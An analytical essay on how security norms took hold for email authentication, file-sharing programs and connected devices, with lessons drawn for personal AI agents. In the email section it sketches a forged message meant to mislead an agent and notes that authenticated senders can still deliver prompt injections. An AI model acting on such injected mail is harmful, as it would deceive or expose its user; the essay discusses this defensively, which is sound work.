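Engineers built that missing check in three stages. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) grew out of discussions among mail administrators in 2003. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) merged designs from Yahoo and Cisco and became a standard in 2007. In 2012 a group of companies that included Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and PayPal published DMARC, which connects the other two checks to the From line.

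Suppose an attacker wants a personal agent to believe that the user's colleague Dana, who works at firm.example, has asked to move Thursday's meeting. The attacker owns the domain attacker.example and sends the message from a server there. The envelope sender is an attacker.example address, but the From line reads dana@firm.example.

| Check | What the receiving server does | Result for the forged message |
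|---|---|---|
| SPF | Looks up which servers may send mail for the domain on the envelope | Pass, because attacker.example lists the attacker's server |
| DKIM | Fetches the public key of the domain named in the message's digital signature and checks that the signature matches | Pass, because the attacker signed with attacker.example's key |
| DMARC | Compares the domains that passed with the domain in the From line | Fail, because neither belongs to firm.example |

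SPF and DKIM pass because each verifies a domain that the attacker chose. DMARC requires at least one of the verified domains to match the From line. Herr and Levine (2026) call this match "alignment" in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current text of the standard. Nearly all domain owners use a relaxed version that counts a subdomain such as news.firm.example as a match for firm.example.

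After the failure, the receiving server looks up firm.example's published policy. With "reject", the domain owner asks receivers to refuse the message, and with "quarantine", to treat it as suspicious, which usually means sending it to the spam folder. With "none", the owner states no preference, and the forgery may land in the inbox. The receiver can also ignore the policy.

A DMARC pass verifies only that the domain's owner authorised the use of its name. An attacker can pass all three checks by registering a lookalike domain or breaking into Dana's real account. The checks could help an agent decide whether a request comes from the user's workplace, but they don't prevent a properly authenticated stranger from sending a prompt injection.

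### Slow adoption, then the 2024 rules

For years few domain owners used DMARC. Among the million most popular domains, SPF use rose from 36.7% in 2014 to 73.6% in 2020, but DMARC use rose only from 0.5% in 2014 to 5.1% in 2018, according to earlier measurements collected in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025). A company that publishes these records mostly protects other people's inboxes, and only if their mail providers check the records. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) concludes that adoption would need outside pressure, and suggests that policymakers or major email providers could make the records compulsory for sensitive domains such as banks.

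The US government acted first, for its own domains. A 2017 directive required federal civilian agencies to adopt all three checks within a year and to move to a "reject" policy. According to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), DMARC use among these agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months. This is good evidence that an order can work quickly, but the government was ordering its own agencies and had no comparable authority over the millions of other domains that send mail.

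Google had some leverage over those domains because their owners wanted to reach Gmail users. In 2022 it began requiring some form of authentication on all mail to Gmail. The number of unauthenticated messages that users received fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules for bulk senders, to take effect in February 2024.

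Google's version applies to anyone who sends about 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts in a day. Bulk senders must use SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy and make sure the From line matches. They must let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click. They must also keep the share of their messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%, and Google advises staying below 0.1%. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* adds that a sender who reaches the 5,000 mark even once counts as a bulk sender permanently.

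The penalty depends on which rule a sender breaks. Mail that fails authentication may bounce or go to the spam folder. A sender whose complaint rate passes 0.3% loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row. Complaints also make Gmail more likely to treat the sender's mail as spam. In November 2025 Google began enforcing the rules more strictly and rejecting more mail outright.

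Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats Google's figures for the first year of its policy. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders were following good security practice. Valimail sells email authentication services and Google was reporting on its own policy, but a change this large is unlikely to be an artefact. These figures measure compliance, though, and fraud could have fallen by much less, since fraudsters can authenticate domains too. Google also reported that users saw 35% fewer scams in the first month of one holiday season than a year earlier, but its *Email scams surge over the holiday* attributes this to new security features in Gmail generally.

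Microsoft followed on May 5, 2025, after about a month's notice, with similar authentication rules for mail to Outlook.com and Hotmail addresses, again for senders of 5,000 messages. It planned to send mail that broke the rules to the junk folder at first and reject it later. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains the error that senders now receive when their mail bounces. In the discussion below *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (2025), Microsoft said it was leaving business customers out for now because their complex mail systems could break DMARC. One sender replied that senders had complex systems too, and called the timeframe "absurdly short".

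All three companies accept a DMARC policy of "none". This let senders comply without risking their own mail, but it also meant they never had to adopt a stricter policy. Berezin, writing on RIPE Labs in 2026, found that only 46.9% of the domains with a DMARC record fully applied a policy of quarantine or reject. The most common record, which 58,064 domains had published word for word, contained only the version number and "none". The share of domains applying a stricter policy had fallen slightly over the previous month. So forgers can still send mail under many of these domains' names, and the owners haven't asked anyone to block it.

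### Who wrote the email norms, and who pays

Volunteers and ordinary administrators excluded open relays from email themselves. For authentication, a few large mailbox providers made the norms binding years after they were written. Volunteers and engineers did not write those norms alone, since the companies that enforced DMARC in 2024 had helped design it in 2012.

The formal standard came last. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's technical standards, moved DMARC onto its standards track only in May 2026. Under the new text, receivers must not reject mail solely because of a "reject" policy. When a mailing list passes on Dana's message, it sends it from its own server and often adds a footer, which breaks her signature and makes an honest message look forged. But Herr and Levine admit that few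 receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and that their advice is unlikely to change this. Mailing list operators adapted years ago by putting the list's own address in the From line. In practice, senders had to accept what the large mailbox providers decided, whatever behaviour the standards body recommended.

People who run small mail servers have the best grounds for complaint. Google's *Email sender guidelines* requires small senders to use either SPF or DKIM, encrypt the connection and have matching DNS records for their server, all of which is inexpensive. Filtering based on reputation is a larger burden. A new server has no history, it may share an address or a range of addresses with spammers, and its owner often can't find out why a large provider is dropping its mail. In 2022 the programmer Carlos Fenollosa gave up the mail server he had run for 23 years because the big providers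 kept blocking his messages, even though he had set up authentication correctly.

Many organisations have moved their mail to the same few companies. *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024) cites a finding that Google handles email for 28.5% of the most popular domains and Microsoft for 10.8%, and suggests that large providers' blocking of network addresses may have contributed to this concentration. Convenience probably contributed more. The 2024 rules worked because senders needed to reach Gmail, which has over 2.5 billion users. A few companies partly controlled email by then, so it is weaker evidence that a system without an owner can enforce its own norms.

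### Napster's successors

Napster, which appeared in 1999, let people copy music from each other's computers. It kept a central index of who had which songs, so a court order against one company was enough to shut it down in 2001. Newer programs had no central index. On the Gnutella network, for example, each program passed search requests to other users' machines, and anyone could copy a shared file without logging in. By 2003 the most popular program, Kazaa, typically had four million users online at once, according to a staff report for the House Committee on Government Reform.

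Kazaa was free, and its makers earned money by bundling it with advertising programs, some of which tracked what people did online. Hobbyists released Kazaa Lite, a copy without those programs. Kazaa's owner, Sharman Networks, responded with copyright complaints, and in 2003 Google removed links to Kazaa Lite from its search results.

### What Kazaa users thought they were sharing

In *Usability and privacy* (2002), Good and Krekelberg studied a different danger, people sharing private files on the Kazaa network. Over twelve hours, they ran 443 searches for "inbox.dbx", the file in which Outlook Express, a common mail program, stored its user's messages. Of these searches, 61% found at least one copy, and 156 different users were sharing theirs. The researchers looked more closely at 20 of these users and found that 19 were also sharing other mail folders, nine were exposing web browser data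 and two had what looked like financial records.

Good and Krekelberg also tested whether anyone was taking advantage. They offered decoy files for 24 hours. Four people downloaded one named "Credit Cards.xls", and two downloaded a fake inbox.

The researchers then gave twelve people a computer with Kazaa installed and asked them to work out which files it was sharing. Ten had used file-sharing programs before. Kazaa was sharing everything on the hard drive, but only two people worked that out. Five thought it was sharing only a folder called "My Shared Folder", and two concluded that it was sharing nothing.

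Kazaa's design explains the mistakes. The program shared the folder where it saved downloads, along with every folder inside it, so someone who chose the C: drive for downloads offered the whole drive to the network. A separate window for choosing shared folders still showed the box next to the drive as unchecked. Most of the participants did not know that Kazaa could share anything besides music, films and software.

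The laboratory test had only twelve participants, and the researchers had chosen the dangerous setting themselves. They also could not tell how much of the network each search reached, so the 156 inboxes don't give a rate. But the two halves of the study support each other, since the laboratory test shows how people could make the mistake and the searches found people who apparently had. The latest version of Kazaa at the time already came with sharing switched off, which protected new users who left the settings alone but not those who turned sharing on and then picked the wrong folder. Years later, Live Science reported that Khaled El Emam and colleagues at the University of Ottawa had still found strangers searching file-sharing networks for other people's medical and financial records.

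### Grokster and FrostWire

The courts did far more damage to these programs than security researchers did, but over copyright infringement, not exposed inboxes. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a company that distributes a program to promote copyright infringement is liable for its users' infringement. Grokster had courted Napster's former users, earned more from advertising the more its users copied, and had not tried to filter out infringing files. It closed within months, and Kazaa's owners settled with the record and film companies the following year. In 2010 a court ordered LimeWire, another popular program, to stop distributing its software.

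LimeWire's code was open, so others could keep developing it without the company. FrostWire had begun as a copy of that code. In 2011 the FTC sued FrostWire's company and its managing member, Angel Leon, over the program's unsafe settings. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2011), FrostWire's Android app was set to share almost all the pictures, videos and music already on a phone as soon as the user installed it. A person with 200 photos who wanted to share only ten had to share all 200 and then stop sharing 190 one at a time, by tapping a small lock icon that the app did not explain.

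US law treats a business practice as unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC argued that exposed photos could lead to identity theft or worse, and that people could not be expected to guess how the app worked. It also argued that sharing private files by default benefited almost nobody and would have been cheap to change. As evidence that FrostWire had departed from normal practice, the FTC said that other file-sharing programs, including FrostWire's own desktop version, did not share users' personal files by default. The FTC separately charged that the desktop program led users to believe their downloads would stay private and then shared them.

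FrostWire settled, and the order barred it from sharing files by default in this way and required it to provide free upgrades to fix the problem. Developers had identified the safer default long before, and the FTC made it a legal obligation for one company that had ignored it. The FTC acted even though the app was free. The same reasoning could apply to a personal agent whose default settings expose files in ways users would not expect, at least if the agent has an identifiable maker within the FTC's reach.

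### Displacement by licensed services

By then licensed services offered much of what people had wanted from Kazaa. Apple opened its iTunes music store in 2003, and Spotify, which let people stream music for free with advertisements, reached the United States in 2011. People who streamed music had no reason to open a folder to strangers. The effect of these services is hard to separate from that of the lawsuits, because both discouraged file sharing in the same years. Many people stopped using the file-sharing programs even though no one had made them safe.

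The comparison with email suggests why nobody inside the file-sharing networks enforced a better norm. A mail server that refuses spam protects its own users. On Kazaa, someone who found a stranger's inbox lost nothing, and users looking for music gained when others shared too much. The harm fell on the user with the wrong settings, who might never find out. Personal agents can cause both kinds of harm. Mail providers have reason to block an agent that sends spam, but when an agent leaks its own user's files, the recipients have no reason to complain.

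BitTorrent is a good counterexample to the idea that the open system lost. It appeared in 2001 and people still use it, including to distribute free software. A BitTorrent user normally shares only the files they have chosen to download or publish, so choosing the wrong download folder doesn't expose a whole disk. This protects users more by limiting access than by warning them, and it came from an open design with no platform vendor or regulator behind it. Open projects can evidently build safer systems when a task can be done with narrow access, such as copying a film, but a personal agent needs access to the user's mailbox to be useful.

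Copyright also makes file sharing an awkward precedent. Record companies had the money and legal grounds to sue both the programs' makers and their users, and many users knew they were breaking the law. OpenClaw's users have no such reason to leave, so a hosted agent such as Muse would have to win them over by being easier to use or more trustworthy.

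## Connected devices: norms set by law

Internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers are small computers, though few owners think of them that way. In the 2010s many shipped with the same password as every other unit of their model, and in 2016 criminals used hundreds of thousands of these devices to knock well-known websites offline. The FTC had made one company change an unsafe default in FrostWire. Governments went further with connected devices and banned shared default passwords across whole markets.

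### Why neither buyers nor makers paid

The maker of a cheap camera typically bought the chip and much of the software from suppliers, then copied the same software, including the password, onto every unit. Giving each camera its own password meant an extra production step, a printed label, and calls from owners who had lost it. Makers expected buyers to change the password, but many didn't, and some had devices that didn't allow it. In 2016 the security company Flashpoint found that devices built on parts from the Chinese supplier XiongMai had a remote-login password that owners couldn't change.

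Updates had a similar problem, because a maker earned money only at the sale and every later update added to its costs. Computerworld's *Mirai botnet explained* notes that many devices had no built-in way to receive updates remotely. Devices also keep running suppliers' old software for a very long time. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a review of ten years of attacks, counts more than 500,000 machines on the internet that still report running Boa, a web server program discontinued in 2005. Some of this software comes in kits from chip makers. Owners generally can't replace such a component, because a device's software comes as one signed package that only the maker can reissue.

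Buyers could not judge any of this in a shop, and a hijacked camera usually kept working as a camera. The harm fell partly on strangers, as Rapid7 (2016) pointed out after the attacks, and they had no contract with the maker.

Existing consumer law was also hard to apply. The FTC sued the router and camera maker D-Link in January 2017, partly over passwords built into its camera software. A judge dismissed the claim that D-Link's practices were unfair, because the FTC had not identified any consumer they had actually harmed. D-Link settled the rest of the case in 2019 by agreeing to a security programme, and it paid no fine.

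### The Mirai botnet

A botnet is a group of hijacked machines that an attacker controls together. The Mirai botnet, which appeared in August 2016, spread by trying a short list of factory passwords on devices it found online. Its operators then used the devices to flood a chosen website or service with traffic until it stopped responding.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) tracked the botnet for seven months, mainly with a "network telescope", a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that recorded all incoming traffic. Infected devices searched for new victims more or less at random, so some of their attempts reached these addresses, and the researchers could recognise them by a quirk in their format. The researchers also used internet-wide scans to identify the devices, decoy devices to collect copies of the malware, and records from companies that had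 been attacked.

The telescope received Mirai traffic from 55.4 million addresses, but this far exceeds the size of the botnet because internet providers often change a device's address. The researchers instead counted the devices active at the start of each hour. Mirai had infected nearly 65,000 devices within 20 hours. The botnet settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September, briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November, and fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

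Most of the infected devices that the researchers could identify were security cameras, video recorders and home routers. The exact mix is uncertain because the researchers could identify the type or maker in only 31.5% of the responses they collected. Dahua, Huawei, ZTE and Cisco were among the manufacturers with the most infected devices.

On October 21, 2016, Mirai attacked Dyn, a company that provided Domain Name System lookups for many large websites. The attack made it hard for people to reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter. About 71% of a sample of 107,000 attacking addresses matched known Mirai devices, so other machines may also have taken part. Dyn may not have been the real target, because the same attackers were going after gaming services and the Dyn addresses they hit were linked to Sony's PlayStation network.

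Mirai first spread through shared passwords, but it reached its largest size in November, after a new variant began exploiting a software flaw in home routers. A unique password would not have stopped that variant. Antonakakis and colleagues therefore called random default passwords a first step, and also recommended automatic updates and closing remote access by default.

### From advice to law

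Security experts had warned about default passwords well before Mirai. In 2012 somebody used default passwords to build Carna, a botnet of about 420,000 devices. The following year US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, advised vendors to give each device its own password and suggested printing it on the case. The advice became binding in stages.

| Step | Who wrote it | Who was bound | Penalty |
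|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on default passwords, 2013 | US-CERT | Nobody | None |
| UK code of practice, October 2018 | The UK's digital ministry and National Cyber Security Centre | Nobody | None |
| California's device law, in force January 2020 | State legislature | Makers of devices sold in California | No amount stated; only public lawyers can enforce it |
| EN 303 645, June 2020 | ETSI, a European standards body | Nobody, unless a law or label relies on it | None |
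| UK product security regime, in force April 2024 | Parliament and ministers | Makers, importers and distributors | Up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 a day |
| EU radio-equipment rules, in force August 2025 | European Commission | Companies selling internet-connected wireless devices in the EU | Set by each country; authorities can also order products off the market |

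The UK government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) has thirteen guidelines for connected devices, which the industry calls the "internet of things" (IoT). Under the first, makers should give every device a unique password that nobody can reset to a shared factory value. The code lists passwords, a contact point for reporting flaws, and software updates first because acting on them would bring the largest benefits soonest. *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services* (2018), a defence of the code by someone involved in it, acknowledges that nothing in the code is ground-breaking. Companies already knew what to do, and because the code was voluntary, it gave careless companies no new reason to do it.

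California's governor signed the state's law two weeks before the final UK code came out. The law requires "reasonable" security. If a device has a password login that works from outside the local network, its maker can meet this requirement by giving each device a unique password or by making the user set a new one before first use. The security researcher Robert Graham objected that the law required makers to add security features when they mostly needed to remove dangerous ones, such as remote logins nobody used. His objection was fair in the case of Mirai, which often got in through a login separate from the one the owner saw. But a legislature would find it hard to list every feature a device should not have.

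EN 303 645 turned the UK code into requirements a laboratory could test. Like California's law, it accepts a password the user has chosen. It also addresses passwords that are unique but easy to guess, such as those that increase by one from each unit to the next.

The UK then made the top three guidelines compulsory. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, describes this as the world's first legislation on the security of consumer connectable products, although California had legislated earlier. The update rule is much weaker than the password rule because a maker must say how long it will provide security updates but may choose the period. In its *PSTI Statement of Compliance*, the home appliance maker Versuni promises updates for at least 60 months from a product's introduction, but a far shorter period could also comply.

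InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* explains that makers declare their own compliance, with no outside testing. The detailed requirements are in the regulations titled *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), which cite EN 303 645. Since December 2025, makers have also been able to rely on security labels from Japan and Singapore. Australia has a similar act that lets a minister set compulsory standards, according to Compliance & Risks' *A New Era of Product Cybersecurity* (2026).

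The EU regulated connected devices through an existing law on radio equipment, which already let authorities keep unsafe wireless products off the market. The Commission added duties to protect networks, personal data and payments, and delayed them by a year while standards bodies finished the technical details. Those standards would have allowed devices that let users skip the password. The Commission accepted the standards only in part, so makers of such devices must get an independent assessment. The broader Cyber Resilience Act will replace these rules in December 2027.

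### Compliance and enforcement

Before the UK rules took effect, DSIT's researchers tried to find out how many manufacturers were ready for them. They identified 394 manufacturers, but only 33 took part in the survey. Of those, 52% already met the password rule for all their products, and another 18% said it didn't apply to them. A separate check of public information on 70 companies found that 46% complied at least partly. Some companies refused to take part in the survey for fear of revealing that they broke the rules, so it probably overstates compliance. It also doesn't cover what manufacturers did after the deadline.

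The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the UK regime. In the year to March 2026, it completed over 100 product assessments and checked more than 200 manufacturers' policies for handling reports of flaws. This is a serious start, given that DSIT's researchers had found 1,024 products on the market. OPSS found some violations and helped companies correct them, but it did not report a compliance rate and describes the work as building evidence for future enforcement.

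OPSS's lists of formal actions for April 2025 to March 2026 include none against a connected device. The lists have headings only for construction products and product safety, so they might leave out actions under the device rules. OPSS does use its powers on other products. It inspected 28 makers of toughened glass and served nine notices prohibiting sales. For connected devices, it seems to have preferred advice so far.

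There is even less evidence from the EU. ComReg's *Product Safety Unit Annual Report 2025*, from Ireland's communications regulator, records that 63% of 10,318 products inspected at customs broke the rules for electrical and radio equipment, and most of those lacked the basic EU conformity mark. These were general checks, and inspectors may have picked suspicious shipments, so the figure can't show how many devices had bad passwords. But the missing marks show that many sellers ignore a rule that is much older and easier to follow than the new ones.

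The laws have not ended device botnets either. According to Censys, a recent one called Kimwolf mainly targeted devices with an exposed remote-control feature meant for programmers. The number of exposed devices fell after a takedown, then returned to roughly its level of a year earlier. Strangers can connect to many of these devices without a password, so making passwords unique does not protect them.

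### The Cyber Trust Mark and Matter

The US federal government chose a voluntary label. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission approved the Cyber Trust Mark, a logo for wireless consumer devices that meet security criteria, with a code that buyers can scan for details such as how long the device will receive updates. Makers that don't take part can't use the logo but face no other penalty. A presidential order in January 2025 called for federal agencies to require the label from their suppliers by January 2027, which would give makers some commercial reason to adopt it.

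The Commission picked UL Solutions, a safety-testing company, to run the programme, then investigated the company's ties to China. UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025, before any product carried the label. Even a working label would influence purchases only if buyers cared about harm to strangers, or at least took the logo as a sign of general quality.

Matter, the industry's own standard, goes further technically than the password laws. Amazon, Apple, Google and many device makers released it in 2022 so that products from different brands would work together. Each certified device carries a digital certificate identifying its maker and model. When someone adds a light bulb at home, the controlling app checks this certificate and uses a setup code, usually printed on the bulb, to start an encrypted connection. Knowing the model's factory settings does not help a stranger gain access to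 the bulb.

Matter secures only the connection it defines. It does not cover a maker's own app, its cloud service or any other remote login on the device, and it does not set how long updates must continue. It also did not cover cameras until November 2025. A company selling cheap video recorders could ignore Matter and lose only the logo and easy pairing with the big companies' apps. Makers joined mainly for compatibility, so Matter brought good security to the companies that joined but did little about the rest.

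### Why the law became the setter

Antonakakis and colleagues contrast connected devices with Windows, iOS and Android, where a few security-conscious vendors control the most sensitive software. There were many device makers, and no such vendor had control over them. Some were large (at least 37% of the manufacturers DSIT's researchers identified had 250 employees or more), but companies entered and left the market quickly, and a promise by the leading brands would not have bound the others.

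Internet providers came closest to having a control point. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5% between September 2016 and February 2017, probably because the provider intervened. Deutsche Telekom quickly repaired its routers after the November attack, which had cut off its own customers. A provider has less reason to act when its customers' cameras are used to attack someone abroad. Online marketplaces, which carried 88% of the brands in DSIT's study, could also have refused to list insecure products, but most of the people who would have benefited were not their customers either.

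Mirai's victims were often in a different country from the infected devices. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices when Mirai made its first famous attack, while half of its targets over the following months were in the United States. A national law applies to a foreign maker only through the products that maker sells in the country. The California and UK laws could still help people elsewhere if makers found it cheaper to use one design everywhere. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

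The password rule also suited legislation because it is easy to check. An inspector can buy two cameras of the same model and compare their passwords, whereas judging whether a maker writes secure software takes far more skill and time. An inspector could just as easily check whether a personal agent asks by default before sending mail. It is much harder to write a law requiring the agent to resist a cleverly worded email, since whether it does depends on the model and the attacker.

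## Theories of why control consolidates, tested on the five cases

Browser and phone makers ended up deciding what plugins and apps could do. A few mailbox providers now enforce the main email norms, licensed services replaced most file sharing, and governments wrote the password rules for connected devices. At least four theories may help explain why control moved in these directions. The cases could contradict each one, which matters because a theory that fits every outcome can't help forecast who will control personal agents.

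### Abuse, cycles, incentives and users

In *The Generative Internet*, the legal scholar Zittrain (2006) calls a technology "generative" if a broad public can build on it without anyone's approval. He feared that this openness would bring about its own end, because a PC that runs any program its owner agrees to will also run malicious ones. For years this did little damage, because hackers frowned on destruction, professionals looked after most networked machines, and nobody made money from viruses. By the early 2000s, none of these conditions held. In a 2003 experiment that Zittrain describes, a researcher put a PC online that seemed to forward email for strangers. Spammers found it within ten hours, and within days they had tried to send 229,468 messages through it to more than three million recipients.

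Zittrain expected buyers to turn to "information appliances", which run only the programs their maker has chosen, or to PCs that increasingly resemble them. He thought warning boxes would not prevent this, because a user facing an unknown program knows only that she wants to run it if it works. The operating system's maker can offer a more informed opinion. If the maker sets the system to block unapproved software by default, it becomes a gatekeeper, even if approval is free. Users would accept this because they undervalue programs that nobody has written yet. Zittrain's theory would be weakened if users stayed with open systems despite heavy abuse, or if companies locked their systems before anyone had abused them.

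Tim Wu, another legal scholar, describes a recurring pattern he calls the Cycle. In *The Master Switch* (2010), he starts it with Alexander Graham Bell and one assistant in an attic. Wu writes that information technologies typically go "from somebody's hobby to somebody's industry" and from open to closed, until new inventions open them again (quoted in Aldrich, *Quote from The Master Switch by Tim Wu*). *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, by Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo, summarises the steps from open to closed: consumers tire of poor quality, established firms fear for their revenue, and a mogul takes control, often with the government's help. An information industry that stayed open for decades, or that matured without a dominant corporation or cartel, would count against Wu's theory.

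Scholars have found problems with Wu's theory even in his own examples. Decherney and colleagues point out that Bell's independent rivals still had 45% of American telephones in 1913, the year a government settlement supposedly sanctioned Bell's monopoly. The sociologist Paul Starr, reviewing the book in The American Prospect (2011), objects that Wu never explains what drives the swings, changes the meaning of "open" and "closed" from chapter to chapter, and looks only at the United States in the twentieth century. Wu blames the slow spread of FM radio on David Sarnoff, who ran the broadcaster RCA, but Starr notes that FM also spread slowly in countries where Sarnoff had no influence. Australia shut down its FM service in 1961 for lack of listeners.

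In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that trouble is likely when the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails. He had studied fraud at cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks became careless and eventually had epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud.

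Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) applies the same reasoning to platform vendors. A vendor still building its market neglects security because strict security makes work harder for the outside developers it needs. After winning the market, the vendor tries to lock users in by adding more security than they need. It would count against the theory if a party fixed a costly problem despite bearing none of the loss, or if a party that bore the loss and could fix the problem cheaply did nothing.

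The fourth theory concerns where new designs come from. *Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) distinguishes users, who benefit from using a product, from manufacturers, who benefit from selling it. In the studies it reviews, between 10% and nearly 40% of users had developed or modified a product. One study sampled users of the security features of Apache, a web server program, and found that 19% had changed the program to suit themselves. Users know their own needs in detail, and they often give their designs away because secrets are hard to keep and other people may improve on the work. Manufacturers then sell the best designs. In the 1970s, for example, windsurfers in Hawaii added footstraps to their boards so they could jump without losing the board, and manufacturers later adopted the idea.

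Von Hippel was writing about products, but if norms work the same way, users would propose them and producers would adopt them later. It would count against this if most norms came from producers or officials. His theory doesn't cover who can exclude people who ignore a norm.

### A worked example of who pays for a fix

An example with invented numbers illustrates Anderson's argument. Suppose a security fix costs a user 10 and cuts the chance of a breach by 15 percentage points, from 20% to 5%. A breach costs the user 40 and other people 160. The user can expect to save 0.15 × 40 = 6, which is less than the fix costs, so the user declines it. The expected saving for everyone together is 0.15 × 200 = 30, so society loses a net benefit of 30 − 10 = 20.

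Suppose a vendor can apply the same fix by default for 1 per user, and each breach costs the vendor 10 in lost reputation. The fix saves the vendor 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 per user, for a net gain of 0.5, so the vendor applies it. The vendor loses far less from each breach than the user does, but it can apply the fix at a tenth of the cost.

Liability changes the user's sum without changing the fix.

| Who pays for a breach | Expected saving to the party deciding | Cost of the fix | Decision |
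|---|---|---|---|
| The user bears only the user's own loss of 40 | 6 | 10 | User declines |
| Somebody refunds the user's loss | 0 | 10 | User declines |
| The user also owes a quarter of other people's losses | 12 | 10 | User buys |
| The user owes all of other people's losses | 30 | 10 | User buys |
| The vendor loses only reputation worth 10 | 1.5 | 1 | Vendor applies the fix |

Making the user liable for slightly more than a sixth of other people's losses is enough to make the fix worth buying. But this works only if the victims can find the user and the user can pay, and victims had no realistic hope of finding the owners of several hundred thousand hijacked cameras. The economist Hal Varian proposed making network operators pay for attacks that come from their networks, since they could pressure their customers or supply the protective software themselves.

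If the new default drives away one user in a hundred, and each user is worth 60, the vendor loses 0.6 per user, which is more than its margin of 0.5, so it leaves the setting alone. This may be part of why browser makers put up with Flash for so long. The vendor's calculation also leaves out what users lose from the restriction, such as an ad blocker that works properly. A restriction that keeps customers from leaving can be profitable even if it prevents no breaches.

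A central default helps most when security depends on the most careless participant. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, give the example of an imaginary island where each family builds a stretch of the flood defences, so everyone's safety depends on the laziest family. A browser with ten plugins has the same weakness, because an attacker needs only one bad plugin. In a model by Varian, such a system becomes less reliable as participants are added, while one that depends on everyone's combined effort becomes more reliable. The search for software flaws may depend on combined effort. Open projects may therefore be good at finding flaws and bad at getting careless people to install the fixes.

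### The five cases side by side

Email takes up two rows here because its two main norms had very different histories.

| Case and norm | Control point | Who bore the harm | Who proposed the norm | Who made it the default | Who could exclude violators | Years from first harm to binding norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins: no outside code without approval | The browser | The browser's user | Volunteers | Mozilla | Google and Microsoft | 10 to 19 |
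| Mobile apps: ask before reading contacts | The phone's operating system | App users and their contacts | Apple, under outside pressure | Apple | Apple | Under 1 to 4 |
| Email: no open relays | Each receiving server | Recipients and relay owners | Volunteers | Mail software makers | Administrators using blocklists | About 3 |
| Email: authenticated senders | Large mailbox providers | Recipients and impersonated senders | Mail administrators, then companies | Google and Yahoo, by requiring it | Google and Yahoo | Nearly 30 |
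| File sharing: private files stay private | None | The user with the wrong settings | Developers | Some developers | The FTC, for one company | 9 for one company, never for the rest |
| Connected devices: no shared passwords | The right to sell the product | Mostly strangers | Security experts and US-CERT | Device makers, under legal pressure | California, the UK and the EU | 8 to 12 |

Several of these entries are debatable, especially the years. For plugins, the longer figure starts with Exploder in 1996, which demonstrated a danger but wasn't a criminal attack. The shorter one starts in 2005, when advertisers were using signed pop-ups to install unwanted software. Both end in 2015, when Google disabled the old plugin interface and Microsoft released a browser without ActiveX.

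Apple added a contacts prompt seven months after a developer caught Path copying address books. But other apps could have been doing the same since the App Store opened in 2008, and the delay would be four years if counted from then. Apple also deserves limited credit for proposing the norm. Its guidelines already contained the rule, but it added the prompt after public exposure and a letter from Congress.

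Forged email has no clear first victim, so the count of years starts with the spam of the mid-1990s and ends in 2024, when Google and Yahoo began to enforce their rules for bulk senders. The norm arguably still isn't binding, since those rules accept a DMARC policy of "none".

File sharing is the hardest of the five cases to classify. Nine years passed between the 2002 study of inboxes exposed on Kazaa and the FTC's action against FrostWire. No rule against exposing private files ever covered the whole market, and the largest companies closed because of copyright law.

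For connected devices, the gap runs from the Carna botnet in 2012 to California's law in 2020 or the UK's in 2024. Carna's operator mainly used it to map the internet, so Mirai in 2016 may be a better starting point, which would cut the gap to four to eight years. The table lists governments as having the power to exclude, although the UK regulator seems to have relied on advice so far.

### Which theory fits which case

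Anderson's theory fits connected devices best, because neither the owners nor the makers bore much of the harm. It also fits open relays, whose owners had little reason to care about spam until blocklists made their own users' mail bounce. The blocklists gave owners a reason to act, much as legal liability would have, but without a court. The slow spread of DMARC fits as well, since its records mainly protect other people's inboxes.

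The theory doesn't fully explain why authentication took so long, since large mailbox providers suffered from spam and could refuse mail. Anderson and Moore point out that the benefit of some protections depends on how many others have adopted them, so everyone may wait for everyone else. This probably accounts for much of the delay. A provider that rejected all unauthenticated mail in 2005 would have blocked a lot of legitimate mail.

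Kazaa is harder for the theory to explain. The user bore the harm and could change the setting, so under the theory the user should have acted, but most people in the laboratory test misjudged what the program was sharing. The theory's defenders could answer that users lacked information, or that Kazaa's maker was the party really able to fix the problem. Both answers seem partly right, but the theory becomes hard to contradict if its defenders can choose the responsible party after seeing the result. Apple is clearer evidence against the claim that platform vendors neglect security while they are growing, because it reviewed and sandboxed outside apps from the day its store opened. Android's early years fit that claim much better.

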